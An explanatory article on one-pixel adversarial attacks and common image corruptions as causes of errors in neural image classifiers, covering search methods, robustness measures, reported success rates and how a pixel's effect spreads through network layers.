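# Single-pixel changes and image corruptions as causes of neural network errors

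## How a classifier reads an image, and what counts as a small change

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "truck". Modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. During training, a computer adjusts the constants in those steps, called weights, over many labelled examples until the network produces the right labels. These networks do well on photographs like those in their training sets, but changes that would not mislead a person can switch the label. Someone may search for a change that defeats a particular network, or the change may have an ordinary cause such as sensor noise, poor focus, fog or file compression.

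Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, recoloured one pixel of a tiny photograph that a network had labelled "dog", and the network then labelled it "cat". Other one-pixel changes to the same photograph produced "airplane", "ship" and every other label on the network's list of ten, each time with about 100 percent confidence. Few pictures are this fragile. In Dodge and Karam's *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (2016), a network labelled a sharp picture of a cat "Persian cat" and a lightly blurred version "toy poodle". A little random noise changed the label to "chow-chow", another breed of dog, while JPEG compression and lower contrast left it correct.

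The errors look alike, but Su and colleagues found their pixel by trying many candidates and watching the network's output, while Dodge and Karam applied a standard blur without tailoring it to the network.

### Pixels, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

A digital picture is a grid of pixels. Each pixel holds three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for the strength of red, green and blue (RGB), so (0, 0, 0) is black and (255, 0, 0) is pure red. Positions in the grid are also whole numbers. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* that many very slight adjustments, such as a rotation by a tiny fraction of a degree, therefore leave the picture unchanged after rounding.

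The dog came from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour images, each 32 pixels wide and 32 high. Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, lists its ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each class has 6,000 images, and the makers set aside 10,000 of the 60,000 for testing. An image has 1,024 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. One pixel is about 0.098 percent of the picture.

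ImageNet is much larger, and its pictures are ordinary photographs. The version that most researchers use comes from an annual competition, which Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. This version has 1,000 classes, including 120 dog breeds, and contains 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The photographs vary in size, so a classifier first resizes or crops them, most often to 224 × 224 pixels. AMD's *YOLO26-cls*, a convolutional classifier from 2026, still takes that size. An image this size has 50,176 pixels, so one pixel is about 0.002 percent of the picture, a share 49 times smaller than in CIFAR-10. Some of the most accurate models use 448 × 448 images, in which one pixel is about 0.0005 percent of the picture.

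ImageNet remains the standard test for classifiers, but faults in its labels affect error counts. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five wrong labels. But Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, relabelled 31,250 validation images from 625 classes and found that for about 14 percent of them, the original label was not among those their annotators accepted. They also found that 38 percent showed objects from more than one class. The best classifier they tested agreed with the original labels 90 percent of the time, and some of the disagreements must come from errors in the labels.

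### From colour values to a label

The basic unit of a network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function:

$$\text{output} = \phi(\mathbf{w}^{T}\mathbf{x} + b)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of inputs, $\mathbf{w}$ the weights, $b$ the constant and $\phi$ the nonlinear function, which in many networks replaces negative sums with zero. A unit connected to every pixel of a photograph would need many weights. A convolutional layer avoids this by giving each unit a small window, often 3 × 3 pixels, and using the same weights at every position. Each such set of weights is called a filter, and it might respond to an edge or a patch of fur anywhere in the picture. Many networks also have pooling layers, which keep only the largest response in each small neighbourhood.

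The receptive field of a unit is the region of the image that can affect its output. It grows with depth, because each layer takes its input from the layer before. After one layer of 3 × 3 filters the receptive field is 3 × 3 pixels, and after two it is 5 × 5. It grows faster after a layer that moves its window in steps of two pixels instead of one. In the network that mislabelled the dog, the third layer uses steps of two, and a unit in the fifth layer has a receptive field of 15 × 15 pixels, over a fifth of a CIFAR-10 image. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) found that a pixel's influence falls with distance from the centre of the receptive field, following a bell curve, so the pixels with much effect fill only a fraction of it.

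Vision transformers apply the transformer, a design from language processing, to pictures cut into square patches (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020, *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*). With patches of 16 × 16 pixels, a 224 × 224 picture becomes a sequence of 196 patches. The network multiplies the 768 colour values in each patch by a table of learned weights to produce a list of numbers called a token. Attention layers then update each token with a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens. A patch in one corner can therefore affect the token for the opposite corner in a single layer, whereas a convolutional network would need many layers.

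One pixel is 1/256 of a 16 × 16 patch, but its effect depends on the model's weights as well as its share of the area, so the other 255 pixels do not necessarily outweigh it. Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, surveyed 32 studies and still list the vulnerability of transformers as a subject for future work. Transformers can also work with smaller patches. Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024), in *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches*, trained transformers that treat every pixel as a token. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws in Patchification*, used a related design that needs less additional computation as the number of tokens grows. As they shrank the patches from 16 × 16 to single pixels, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 82.6 to 84.6 percent. Large patches are mainly a way to save computation, and in a model that treats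 each pixel as a token, changing one pixel changes an entire token.

Whatever the design, the last layer produces one score $z_k$ for each label $k$. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier returns the label with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. If the remaining probability is evenly spread, the top label can have just over 10 percent with ten classes, or just over 0.1 percent with 1,000 classes. A reported change of label may therefore reflect a near tie or a complete reversal, like the dog at about 100 percent.

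High confidence is also poor evidence that an answer is right. Blur tends to lower confidence. Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) found in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks* that a network's probabilities spread over more labels as its input became blurrier. A system could treat low confidence as a warning and ask for another photograph, but this warning can fail completely. *SPOOF* (2025) describes a search that changes random pixels and keeps the changes that raise the probability of some label. People cannot recognise anything in the resulting pictures, but modern classifiers label them with high confidence. A vision transformer with 16 × 16 patches needed the fewest trials of the networks in that experiment.

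A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which it switches from one label to another. A CIFAR-10 image can be treated as a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions, one for each colour value. The boundary between "dog" and "cat" is the surface on which those two labels tie for the highest probability. Recolouring one pixel moves the point along just three of the 3,072 dimensions, though possibly a long way. Morshed and colleagues attribute one-pixel errors to boundaries in such spaces being highly irregular and often passing close to natural images. The dog photograph fits this account, since changing a single pixel could switch its label to any of the nine others.

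### Two ways to limit a change

Replacing a picture of a dog with a picture of a cat should change a classifier's answer, so a claim about small changes needs a limit on the size of the change. The original image is $x$, the altered image is $x'$, and the difference between them is $\delta = x' - x$.

An L0 limit caps the number of pixels that change and leaves the size of each change free. This cap is the pixel budget. For a one-pixel attack it is

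$$\|\delta\|_0 \le 1,$$

where $\|\delta\|_0$ counts the altered pixels, and a pixel counts once even if its red, green and blue values all change. An L-infinity limit does the reverse. It lets every pixel change but caps the largest change to any single colour value:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \epsilon.$$

*Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) reports attacks with $\epsilon$ set to 5, 10 and 20 on the scale of 0 to 255. At $\epsilon = 10$, every value in the image may change by up to 10, so a red value of 100 may end up anywhere from 90 to 110.

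These limits permit very different pictures. In Su and colleagues' successful attacks on the type of network that mislabelled the dog, the altered pixel moved by an average of 123 levels per colour, about twelve times what an L-infinity limit of 10 permits. Raising every pixel's red value by one level would be invisible, but it would change all 1,024 pixels. The limits also allow vastly different numbers of pictures. A CIFAR-10 image has about 17 billion one-pixel variants (1,024 positions times 16.8 million colours). If every colour value may move by one level up or down, there are up to $3^{3072}$ variants, a number with 1,466 digits.

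Neither limit is a good measure of what people notice. One bright pixel can stand out on a plain background. Sliding a photograph sideways by one pixel leaves it looking the same, but in a detailed scene it changes nearly all the pixels, and it changes those along sharp edges a great deal. Blur has a similar effect. It is more natural to limit such changes by the setting that produces them, such as the angle of a rotation or the width of a blur. Pei and colleagues take this approach, which leaves few enough pictures to check them all. For a 299 × 299 image, rotations of up to two degrees either way require at most 95,496 checks.

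### Three definitions of robustness

A limit says which changes are permitted. It remains to decide how to score a classifier over them. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, set out three measures that much later work has adopted. They start from ordinary accuracy, the probability that a classifier $f$ returns the correct label $y$ for an image $x$ drawn from a collection $\mathcal{D}$:

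$$\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(x) = y\big)$$

Adversarial robustness is accuracy under the worst change within a limit $b$:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta) = y\big)$$

The subscript $p$ stands for the kind of limit, such as 0 or infinity. Taken literally, this formula applies one and the same $\delta$ to every image. Su and colleagues, like most attackers, choose a new change for each image, which is harder on the classifier. To describe that, the minimum has to move inside:

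$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_p \le b} \mathbb{1}\big(f(x+\delta) = y\big)\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the bracketed statement is true and 0 when it is false, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. An image now counts as a success only if the classifier is right under every permitted change.

Corruption robustness is average accuracy over a set $C$ of corruptions $c$, such as blur or fog, ideally weighted by how often each occurs in the world:

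$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\big]$$

Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark ImageNet-C puts this into practice with 75 corruptions.

Perturbation robustness measures whether the prediction stays the same under slight changes $\varepsilon$ from a set $\mathcal{E}$, again chosen without regard to the classifier:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal{E}}\big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(\varepsilon(x)) = f(x)\big)\big]$$

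Suppose a classifier correctly labels 999 of 1,000 slightly altered versions of a photograph. Its average accuracy on that photograph is 99.9 percent, but its worst-case accuracy is zero because it mislabels one version. A classifier can therefore have high average accuracy and still fail every time against an attacker who can find such a version of each photograph.

Perturbation robustness does not use the correct label $y$, so mistakes in ImageNet's labels do not affect it, but a classifier can also get a perfect score by being consistently wrong. A classifier that answered "dog" for every picture in the CIFAR-10 test set would have a perturbation robustness of 100 percent and an accuracy of 10 percent.

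The choice between worst case and average is separate from the choice of change. Hendrycks and Dietterich pair the worst case with small additions to the colour values and the average with corruptions, as most of the field does. But one can also look for the worst blur or rotation. Pei and colleagues, for example, call a system "locally safe" for an image only if it behaves acceptably at every setting in the permitted range.

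### When images differ from the training data

Ordinary accuracy is a good forecast only if the pictures a classifier meets in use resemble those in its training set. A distribution shift is any difference between the two. In symbols, the joint distribution of images and correct labels changes:

$$P_{\text{train}}(x, y) \ne P_{\text{use}}(x, y)$$

Kisel and colleagues relabelled ImageNet, which changed the correct answers for some of the test photographs but left the photographs the same. A classifier trained on the old labels and tested on the new ones therefore faces a shift that comes entirely from the labels.

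In a covariate shift the images change but the correct label for a given image does not:

$$P_{\text{train}}(x) \ne P_{\text{use}}(x), \qquad P_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{use}}(y \mid x)$$

Blur is a standard image corruption. Vasiljevic and colleagues observe that people mostly upload their better photographs, so training sets collected from the web contain few blurred ones. When they applied a strong defocus blur to ImageNet's validation images, a network's five most probable labels included the correct one for 61 percent of the images, down from 91 percent without the blur. Brief further training on a mixture of sharp and blurred images raised the figure to 87 percent. The blurred images still contained most of the information needed to classify them correctly, but the original network had not learned to use it.

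People decide whether a blurred picture of a dog still shows a dog, and that judgement gets harder as the picture degrades. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, asked 15 people to tell ten breeds of dog apart in blurred and noisy photographs. People did much better than the networks, including networks with extra training on the same kind of distortion. But people's accuracy also fell, and it fell faster under blur than under noise. A person would also make some of the errors that networks make on heavily blurred images.

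The unrecognisable pictures in *SPOOF* are further from the training data. They are out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike anything well represented in that data. No label on the classifier's list is correct for them, so a classifier that must always choose from the list cannot be right, and accuracy is not a meaningful measure.

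## Searching for one pixel that changes the label

The simplest way to look for a vulnerable pixel is to pick one at random, recolour it and check whether the label changes. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan tried this in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (2016), about a year before Su and colleagues attacked the dog photograph. In a black-box attack like theirs, the attacker can submit pictures to a network and see its outputs but has no access to its weights.

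Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan drew 1,000 test images from each of several collections and ignored those that the network already mislabelled. In each trial, they took a fresh copy of an image, chose a pixel at random and changed its colour at one of four strengths. For each CIFAR-10 image, they ran 512 trials, half the number of pixels in the image. They called a pixel "critical" if its new colour made the network give a wrong label.

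At the greatest strength, almost 80 percent of the CIFAR-10 pixels tested were critical. But this strength could push colours outside the range an image can contain, so the figure does not apply to real pictures. Even the weakest changes altered the label of some images, in one case from "automobile" to "truck" and in another from "cat" to "dog", and the altered picture often looked the same as the original.

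Critical pixels were rarer in MNIST, which contains 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, and in STL-10, which contains 96 × 96 photographs. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan suggest this is because most pixels in an MNIST image are blank background, and because one pixel matters less in a larger photograph. For ImageNet, they changed random sets of 50 pixels instead, about 0.1 percent of the picture, and allowed 5,000 trials per image.

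Their second method keeps every colour within the valid range. It starts with a random tenth of the pixels, finds those that most reduce the probability of the correct label when changed, and then searches small squares around them. On CIFAR-10 it made two networks misclassify about 98 percent of images, but it changed 30 or more pixels in each image. Su and colleagues wanted to know how often a better search could succeed by changing a single pixel to a valid colour.

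### Differential evolution step by step

Su and colleagues used differential evolution, a general trial-and-error method that keeps a list of candidate solutions, combines them to make new ones and retains the better ones. The attacker needs to see the probability of each label, but not the network's weights.

Each candidate is a list of five numbers, $(x, y, R, G, B)$, giving a pixel's position and new colour. For example, (13, 14, 250, 60, 10) turns the pixel in column 13 and row 14 bright red. The search begins with 400 candidates. Their positions are spread evenly over the image, and their colour values come from a bell curve centred on 128 with a standard deviation of 127, which makes strong colours common.

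In each round, or generation, the program makes one new candidate, called a child, for every candidate on the list. It picks three existing candidates at random and combines them:

$$\mathbf{v}_i = \mathbf{c}_{r_1} + F\,(\mathbf{c}_{r_2} - \mathbf{c}_{r_3}), \qquad F = 0.5$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the child and $\mathbf{c}_{r_1}$, $\mathbf{c}_{r_2}$ and $\mathbf{c}_{r_3}$ are the three candidates. Suppose the candidates are (10, 12, 200, 40, 30), (14, 20, 250, 100, 10) and (8, 16, 150, 60, 50). The second minus the third is (6, 4, 100, 40, −40). Adding half of that to the first gives the bright red candidate above.

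Su and colleagues print a plus sign where this formula has a minus, almost certainly a misprint. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2018), in *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution*, print the same plus sign but describe the step in words as adding a scaled difference. If all three candidates are in column 16, the standard formula puts the child in column 16 too, but a plus sign would put it in column 32, at the edge of the picture.

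Using differences also adjusts the step size automatically. At first the candidates lie far apart, so the differences are large and the search covers the whole image. Once they gather around a promising pixel, the differences shrink and the search makes smaller changes to position and colour.

The program then paints the child's pixel on a fresh copy of the image and runs the network. When the aim is a particular wrong label, the child's score is the probability of that label. On ImageNet, where any wrong label would do, Su and colleagues instead minimized the probability of the true label. The program compares the child only with its "parent", the candidate at the same place on the list, and keeps the better of the two. A very good candidate therefore cannot quickly replace the others, and the search continues to explore different parts of the image.

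The search ran for at most 100 generations. It stopped early on CIFAR-10 images from the website Kaggle once the wrong label's probability passed 50 percent, and on ImageNet images once the true label's probability fell below 5 percent. Su and colleagues then checked whether a wrong label had the highest probability.

A full run tests 400 initial candidates and 40,000 children. That is about one in 425,000 of the 17 billion one-pixel variants of a CIFAR-10 image. In the Kaggle experiment, Su and colleagues ran a separate search for each of the nine wrong labels, which raises the maximum to about 364,000 tests per image, or one in 47,000 variants. Successful attacks took fewer tests, averaging between 12,400 and 20,000 depending on the network.

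The search can therefore fail even when an image has a vulnerable pixel. The success rates below are minimum estimates of the share of images that have one, and Su and colleagues expected the rates to rise with more candidates or more generations.

### Success rates on CIFAR-10

Su and colleagues attacked three convolutional networks. The All Convolutional Network (AllConv), which mislabelled the dog, replaces most pooling layers with convolutional layers. Network in Network adds layers of 1 × 1 filters between layers of larger filters, and VGG16 is a deeper network of 3 × 3 filters. The table gives the percentage of images on which each search changed the label.

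| Network | Kaggle images, differential evolution | Kaggle images, random search | Original CIFAR-10, differential evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 68.71 | 49.70 | 22.60 |
| Network in Network | 72.85 | 41.72 | 35.20 |
| VGG16 | 63.53 | 15.57 | 31.40 |

The Kaggle images come from a test set of 300,000, many of them already altered. Kaggle did not release the method, but Su and colleagues saw rotated, clipped and blurred images, and some with a few random bad pixels. They took 500 images for each network, including ones the network misclassified, and used the network's own answer as the starting label. An attack counted as a success if it changed that answer, even to the correct label. The Kaggle rates therefore measure how easily the label changes, not how often one pixel turns a right answer into a wrong one.

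On the original CIFAR-10 test set, Su and colleagues attacked only images that the network classified correctly, so each success was a new error. The average success rate over the three networks fell from 68 to 30 percent, and the average confidence in the wrong label fell from 73 to 57 percent.

Leaving out the misclassified images explains little of this drop. AllConv misclassified about 13 percent of the Kaggle images. Even if all of them had a vulnerable pixel, excluding them would lower the attack's success rate on AllConv only from 69 to about 64 percent. Most of the difference must come from the cleaner images or from small changes that Su and colleagues made to the networks and the search. They point out that the networks were more accurate and more confident on the clean images, which makes a label harder to change.

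The choice of images also changed the ranking of the networks. VGG16 resisted the attack best on the Kaggle images, but AllConv was the most resistant on the original images. A ranking from one test set is therefore weak evidence that one design is safer than another.

The fairest single estimate from these experiments is that changing one pixel can change the label of about 30 percent of ordinary, correctly classified CIFAR-10 photographs. That is still a large share for a one-pixel change, even a strong one. In the Kaggle experiment, each of the pixel's colour values moved by an average of 123 to 145 levels, depending on the network.

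Spreading the change over more pixels makes it fainter. In 2018 experiments, Su and colleagues let the attack change five pixels and penalised strong colours. The attack changed the labels of 61 to 78 percent of images on the same three types of network, with an average change of 15 to 23 levels per colour value.

### Success rates on ImageNet

In the much smaller ImageNet experiment, Su and colleagues attacked 150 test images, resized to 227 × 227 pixels, on AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. Changing one pixel altered the label for 16.04 percent of them. With so few images, the true rate for this network and search could plausibly be between 11 and 23 percent.

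The winning wrong label had an average probability of 22.91 percent, far below the dog photograph's 100 percent. This was partly because the search lowered the true label's probability without favouring any particular replacement.

An image of this size has about 50 times as many one-pixel variants as a CIFAR-10 image, and Su and colleagues did not enlarge the search to match. Some of the drop from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet may therefore come from searching a smaller fraction of the variants, as well as from one pixel being a smaller share of the image. AlexNet was also a weak classifier by later standards, with 57 percent accuracy in this test, so the 16 percent figure is a poor guide to newer networks.

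### How the headline figures changed

People quote different success rates for this attack because Su and colleagues revised their paper several times. In November 2017, they reported that changing one pixel could change the label of 70.97 percent of images from the CIFAR-10 test set, with an average confidence of 97.47 percent. In the final abstract, they reported 68.36 percent, at 73.22 percent confidence, and specified that the images came from the Kaggle version of the test set.

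The lower confidence probably has more to do with the search than with the networks. In 2017 the program kept searching until the wrong label reached 99 percent confidence or 75 generations had passed. In the final version it stopped at 50 percent, so it didn't go on to look for changes that would produce more confident errors.

The ImageNet success rate changed much more. In February 2018, Su and colleagues reported a rate of 41.22 percent on 600 validation images, with an average confidence of 5.52 percent. The final version reports 16.04 percent on 150 test images, with an average confidence of 22.91 percent, and does not explain the change. One sentence still gives a confidence of 5.53 percent, apparently left over from the earlier text.

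Five-pixel experiments from the same year already gave reason to doubt the 41 percent rate for one pixel. In those experiments, the attack changed only 31.87 percent of AlexNet's labels on ImageNet. An attacker who can change five pixels can also change just one, so the higher one-pixel rate must come from differences between the searches or the images. The penalty on strong colours may explain part of the gap.

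Surveys still repeat the early figure of 70.97 percent. Morshed and colleagues use the later figures of 68 percent for CIFAR-10 and 16 percent for ImageNet. However, the 68 percent comes from the altered Kaggle images and is more than twice the rate on the original test set.

### How common vulnerable pixels are

Random search provides a useful comparison, because its success depends directly on how many one-pixel changes work. If a fraction $q$ of an image's variants change the label, the chance that $n$ random trials find at least one is

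$$1 - (1 - q)^n.$$

Su and colleagues ran such a search on the Kaggle images and succeeded on about half of them with AllConv. They conclude that vulnerable pixels are quite common, but they report the number of trials inconsistently. One passage describes 100 random changes per image, and another mentions 80,000 evaluations for both methods. If one variant in 100 changes the label, a search with 100 trials has a 63 percent chance of finding one. With 80,000 trials, the chance is the same when only one variant in 80,000 changes the label.

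The two readings differ by a factor of 800. Even the lower one, one in 80,000, implies that in a CIFAR-10 image where random search works, more than 200,000 combinations of position and colour change the label, and the attacker needs to find only one of them.

A low success rate from random search is not good evidence that a network is robust. Random changes fooled VGG16 on 16 percent of images, which would make it look far safer than the other two networks, but differential evolution fooled it on 64 percent, almost as many as the others. VGG16 evidently had fewer single-pixel changes per image that would fool it, but differential evolution could still find them by following small rises in the wrong label's probability.

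### Some labels change more easily than others

Most successful attacks change the label to a similar class. Su and colleagues counted the successes for each pair of classes and found that one pixel often changed "cat" to "dog" but hardly ever changed "cat" to "automobile". The dog photograph that could be given all nine other labels was rare. Single-pixel changes could give the average Kaggle image about two different wrong labels.

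The pattern was roughly symmetrical, so if one pixel often changed one label to another, the reverse change was usually common too. We would expect this if the decision boundary between cats and dogs, for example, runs close to many photographs of both. There were exceptions, such as on the original test set, where one pixel often changed "ship" to "airplane" but much less often changed "airplane" to "ship".

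Su and colleagues suggest that such lopsided pairs depend on the shape of the boundary as well as its distance. A class that occupies a long, thin region would have many images near its edge, where they are easy to push out, but images from other classes would be hard to push in. In the Kaggle experiment, the exceptions differed across the three networks. This suggests that they arose from how each network divided up the space, since a cause in the photographs should have affected all three.

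### Trying every pixel

An exhaustive search tests every one-pixel variant of an image, so if none changes the label, the image has no one-pixel error. A failed attack can't establish this, because it may have missed a variant that does change the label. But a single CIFAR-10 image has 17 billion variants, and testing them all at 10,000 per second would take about 20 days.

Greyscale digits are much easier to search. An MNIST image has 784 pixels and 256 shades, so it has just under 200,000 one-pixel variants, and a graphics processor can test them all. An exhaustive search of the 10,000 MNIST test images found vulnerable pixels in 2.16 percent of them, although the network misclassified only 0.22 percent of the unaltered digits. The vulnerable pixels tended to be next to each other, and long runs of neighbouring shades had the same effect. Checking one pixel in every 2 × 2 block would take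 a quarter of the work and still find about 95 percent of the attacks. Morshed and colleagues list a search on MNIST that detects more than 99 percent of attacks in a tenth of the time of a full search.

For colour images, *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduces CornerSearch, which shortens the search by trying only eight colours at every position. These are the corners of the colour cube, where red, green and blue are each either at zero or at full strength: black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan and magenta. A CIFAR-10 image then needs 8,192 tests. The search can miss a pixel that changes the label only when set to an intermediate colour.

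If no single pixel works, CornerSearch ranks the one-pixel changes by how far each moved the network towards a wrong label. It then combines changes from the top of the ranking at random, first two at a time, then three, and so on. With the 100 best changes on the list, the probability of drawing the one at rank $i$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{2 \cdot 100 - 2i + 1}{100^2},$$

so the program picks the best change 199 times as often as the hundredth. Testing these combinations does not depend on earlier results, which allows a computer to process them in large batches.

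Croce and Hein ran CornerSearch on 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 test images with a Network in Network classifier. The median number of pixels needed to change the label was two, so two pixels were enough for at least half of the images, while one pixel was enough for fewer than half. This is consistent with the 35 percent success rate of one-pixel changes found by differential evolution, a quite different search method, on the same type of network.

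In Croce and Hein's tests, access to the network's weights did not help three rival attacks, which needed medians of 11, 12 and 47 pixels. This is probably because they rely on gradients, which describe the effect of very small changes in colour. Turning a dark pixel bright yellow is a large change, and its effect can be quite different from what the gradient predicts.

### Larger images and faster searches

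CornerSearch requires a lot of computation on photographs of ordinary size, since a 224 × 224 image needs about 400,000 tests before the search tests any pairs of pixels. Croce and Hein tried it against ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on 89 correctly classified images from Restricted ImageNet, which has nine broad classes in place of ImageNet's 1,000 narrow ones. The search succeeded on 93 percent of the images, but it changed a median of 50 pixels.

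Fifty pixels are about 0.1 percent of such an image, and two pixels are about 0.2 percent of a CIFAR-10 image, so an attacker has to change a similarly small share of the pixels in both cases. A one-pixel limit is much stricter for a large photograph. The broad classes also made the attack harder, because confusing one breed of dog with another no longer counted as an error.

In *Pixle*, Pomponi, Scardapane and Uncini (2022) compared their own attack with one they label "OnePixel", which they report setting to change five pixels. The "OnePixel" success rates on ImageNet were 47.7 percent for ResNet-50 and 31.9 percent for VGG16, two to three times what Su and colleagues found for AlexNet, but these are not results for single-pixel changes. The same applies to the "OnePixel" rates of 64.7 and 84.5 percent on CIFAR-10.

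Pomponi and colleagues' own attack, Pixle, copies pixels from one part of a picture to another, so it adds no new colours. Moving one pixel at a time, it fooled both ImageNet networks on about 95 percent of images, but had to overwrite 24 to 29 pixels on average. It occasionally succeeded with one. In one example, a single copied pixel changed the label of an indigo bunting, a small blue songbird, to "vase". One-pixel errors therefore occur on ImageNet networks more recent than AlexNet, although this example does not show how often.

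Other researchers have tried to reduce the number of times that an attacker must run the network. Morshed and colleagues describe several of these methods:

- OPPSLA generates short programs that guide the choice of pixels, and needs about a third as many runs as differential evolution. A program developed on one network can also work on another.
- RISOPA combines an evolutionary search with information about gradients and is up to 57 times faster, but the attacker needs partial access to the model.
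- CriPI concentrates on the most influential pixels and takes about a minute per image. Its success rate of 83 percent on CIFAR-10 is for five pixels.
- OPA4HR is designed for high-resolution images. It estimates gradients by making small changes and measuring how the output responds, which roughly halves the number of runs.

These savings matter to an attacker who pays for each run or is allowed only a limited number. They are much weaker evidence of how many images are vulnerable. Finding the same pixels in half the time doesn't change the success rate, and the review gives no success rate for OPA4HR on large images.

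### What the 2026 review found

Morshed and colleagues selected 32 studies that appeared between October 2017 and February 2026, and judged most of them to be carefully designed but narrow. Many used only CIFAR-10, MNIST or simple synthetic pictures, and the reviewers considered the images highly diverse in just four. They rated 28 of the studies as reproducible, although only two came with complete code.

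The studies also used different networks, numbers of trials and definitions of success. Morshed and colleagues therefore warn against ranking search methods by their published success rates. For example, when the original paper was revised, a change of test set more than halved the success rate of an otherwise nearly identical attack.

Morshed and colleagues also doubt that one-pixel attacks are much of a practical threat on their own. An attacker needs exact control over the digital image just before it enters the network. Sensor noise, lighting changes and compression can easily disturb the chosen pixel when the image comes from a camera. The concern is greater for systems that receive files directly, such as online services that analyze medical scans. They see the attack mainly as a way to find weak points in a classifier.

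The largest gap in this evidence concerns vision transformers. Almost all of the 32 studies tested convolutional networks such as VGG and ResNet, and none measured whether dividing an image into patches protects against one-pixel changes. Morshed and colleagues hypothesize that a patch might dilute the effect of a single pixel, and they propose running the same attacks on both kinds of network under identical conditions.

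Their review may have missed relevant work. They could not obtain 25 promising papers, and their search terms required the phrase "one-pixel attack" or "single-pixel attack", which would exclude some studies of attacks that change slightly more pixels. The experiment in *SPOOF* gives some reason to doubt that patches are a strong defence, since a transformer with 16 × 16 patches was the easiest network to fool. But that search could keep changing more pixels until it succeeded, so it does not show how a transformer would respond when only one pixel changes.

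## How the effect of one pixel spreads through a network

An attacker needs only a network's inputs and outputs to find a vulnerable pixel. To see why changing that pixel causes an error, researchers compare the network's internal values layer by layer, before and after the change.

### One pixel through two layers

Suppose a pixel in the middle of a greyscale picture becomes 90 levels brighter, and the first layer has a 3 × 3 filter whose nine weights are all 1/3. The filter moves across the picture one pixel at a time, so it covers the altered pixel at nine positions. At each position, the weighted sum rises by 90 × 1/3 = 30. These sums form a grid of numbers called a feature map, so changing one pixel alters a 3 × 3 block of the map.

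A second layer with the same filter widens the difference to a 5 × 5 block. The middle unit takes in all nine altered values, so its sum rises by 9 × 30 × 1/3 = 90, as much as the pixel changed. A corner unit takes in only one, so its sum rises by 10. After $L$ such layers, the difference can be $2L + 1$ values wide. Sixteen layers are enough for a pixel in the middle of a CIFAR-10 image to affect every position.

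Whether the difference grows or fades depends on the weights. If all nine weights were 1/9, the largest difference after two layers would be 10 instead of 90. If the second filter's weights added up to zero, the nine equal increases would cancel out in the middle of the block. The nonlinear function can also stop a change. If it replaces negative sums with zero, a unit whose sum rises from −50 to −20 outputs zero both times.

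Real layers have many filters. The AllConv network that mislabelled the dog has 96 in each of its first two layers, so one pixel can alter up to 864 values in the first layer and 2,400 in the second. *Layer-Specific Lipschitz Modulation for Fault-Tolerant Multimodal Representation Learning* (2026) contrasts this gradual spread with a fully connected layer, where every unit takes in every input, so a local change reaches all the outputs at once as many small differences.

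### Propagation maps

Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, introduced the propagation map to make this spread visible. They run a network on the original picture and on the altered one, and subtract one set of feature maps from the other. At each position in a layer, they keep the largest difference that any filter shows:

$$PM_i = \max_k \left|FM_{i,k} - FM_{i,k}^{adv}\right|$$

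Here $FM_{i,k}$ is the feature map of filter $k$ in layer $i$ for the original picture, and $FM_{i,k}^{adv}$ is the same map for the altered picture. In the example above, the second layer's propagation map would be a 5 × 5 block with 90 in the middle and 10 in the corners. Another version of the map takes the average over the filters instead of the maximum. The absolute-value signs come from Vargas and Su's published version (2020) because they are missing from the earlier text.

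Vargas and Su ran 1,000 one-pixel attacks on CIFAR-10 images against a ResNet, a type of network in which each block of layers adds its output to its input, and 318 changed the label. In one example, where the label changed to "automobile", the difference caused by the attack began as a small spot, then strengthened and faded several times as it passed through the layers. By the last layer, it strongly affected more than a quarter of the map. Averaged over all 318 successful attacks, the difference also spread and strengthened with depth.

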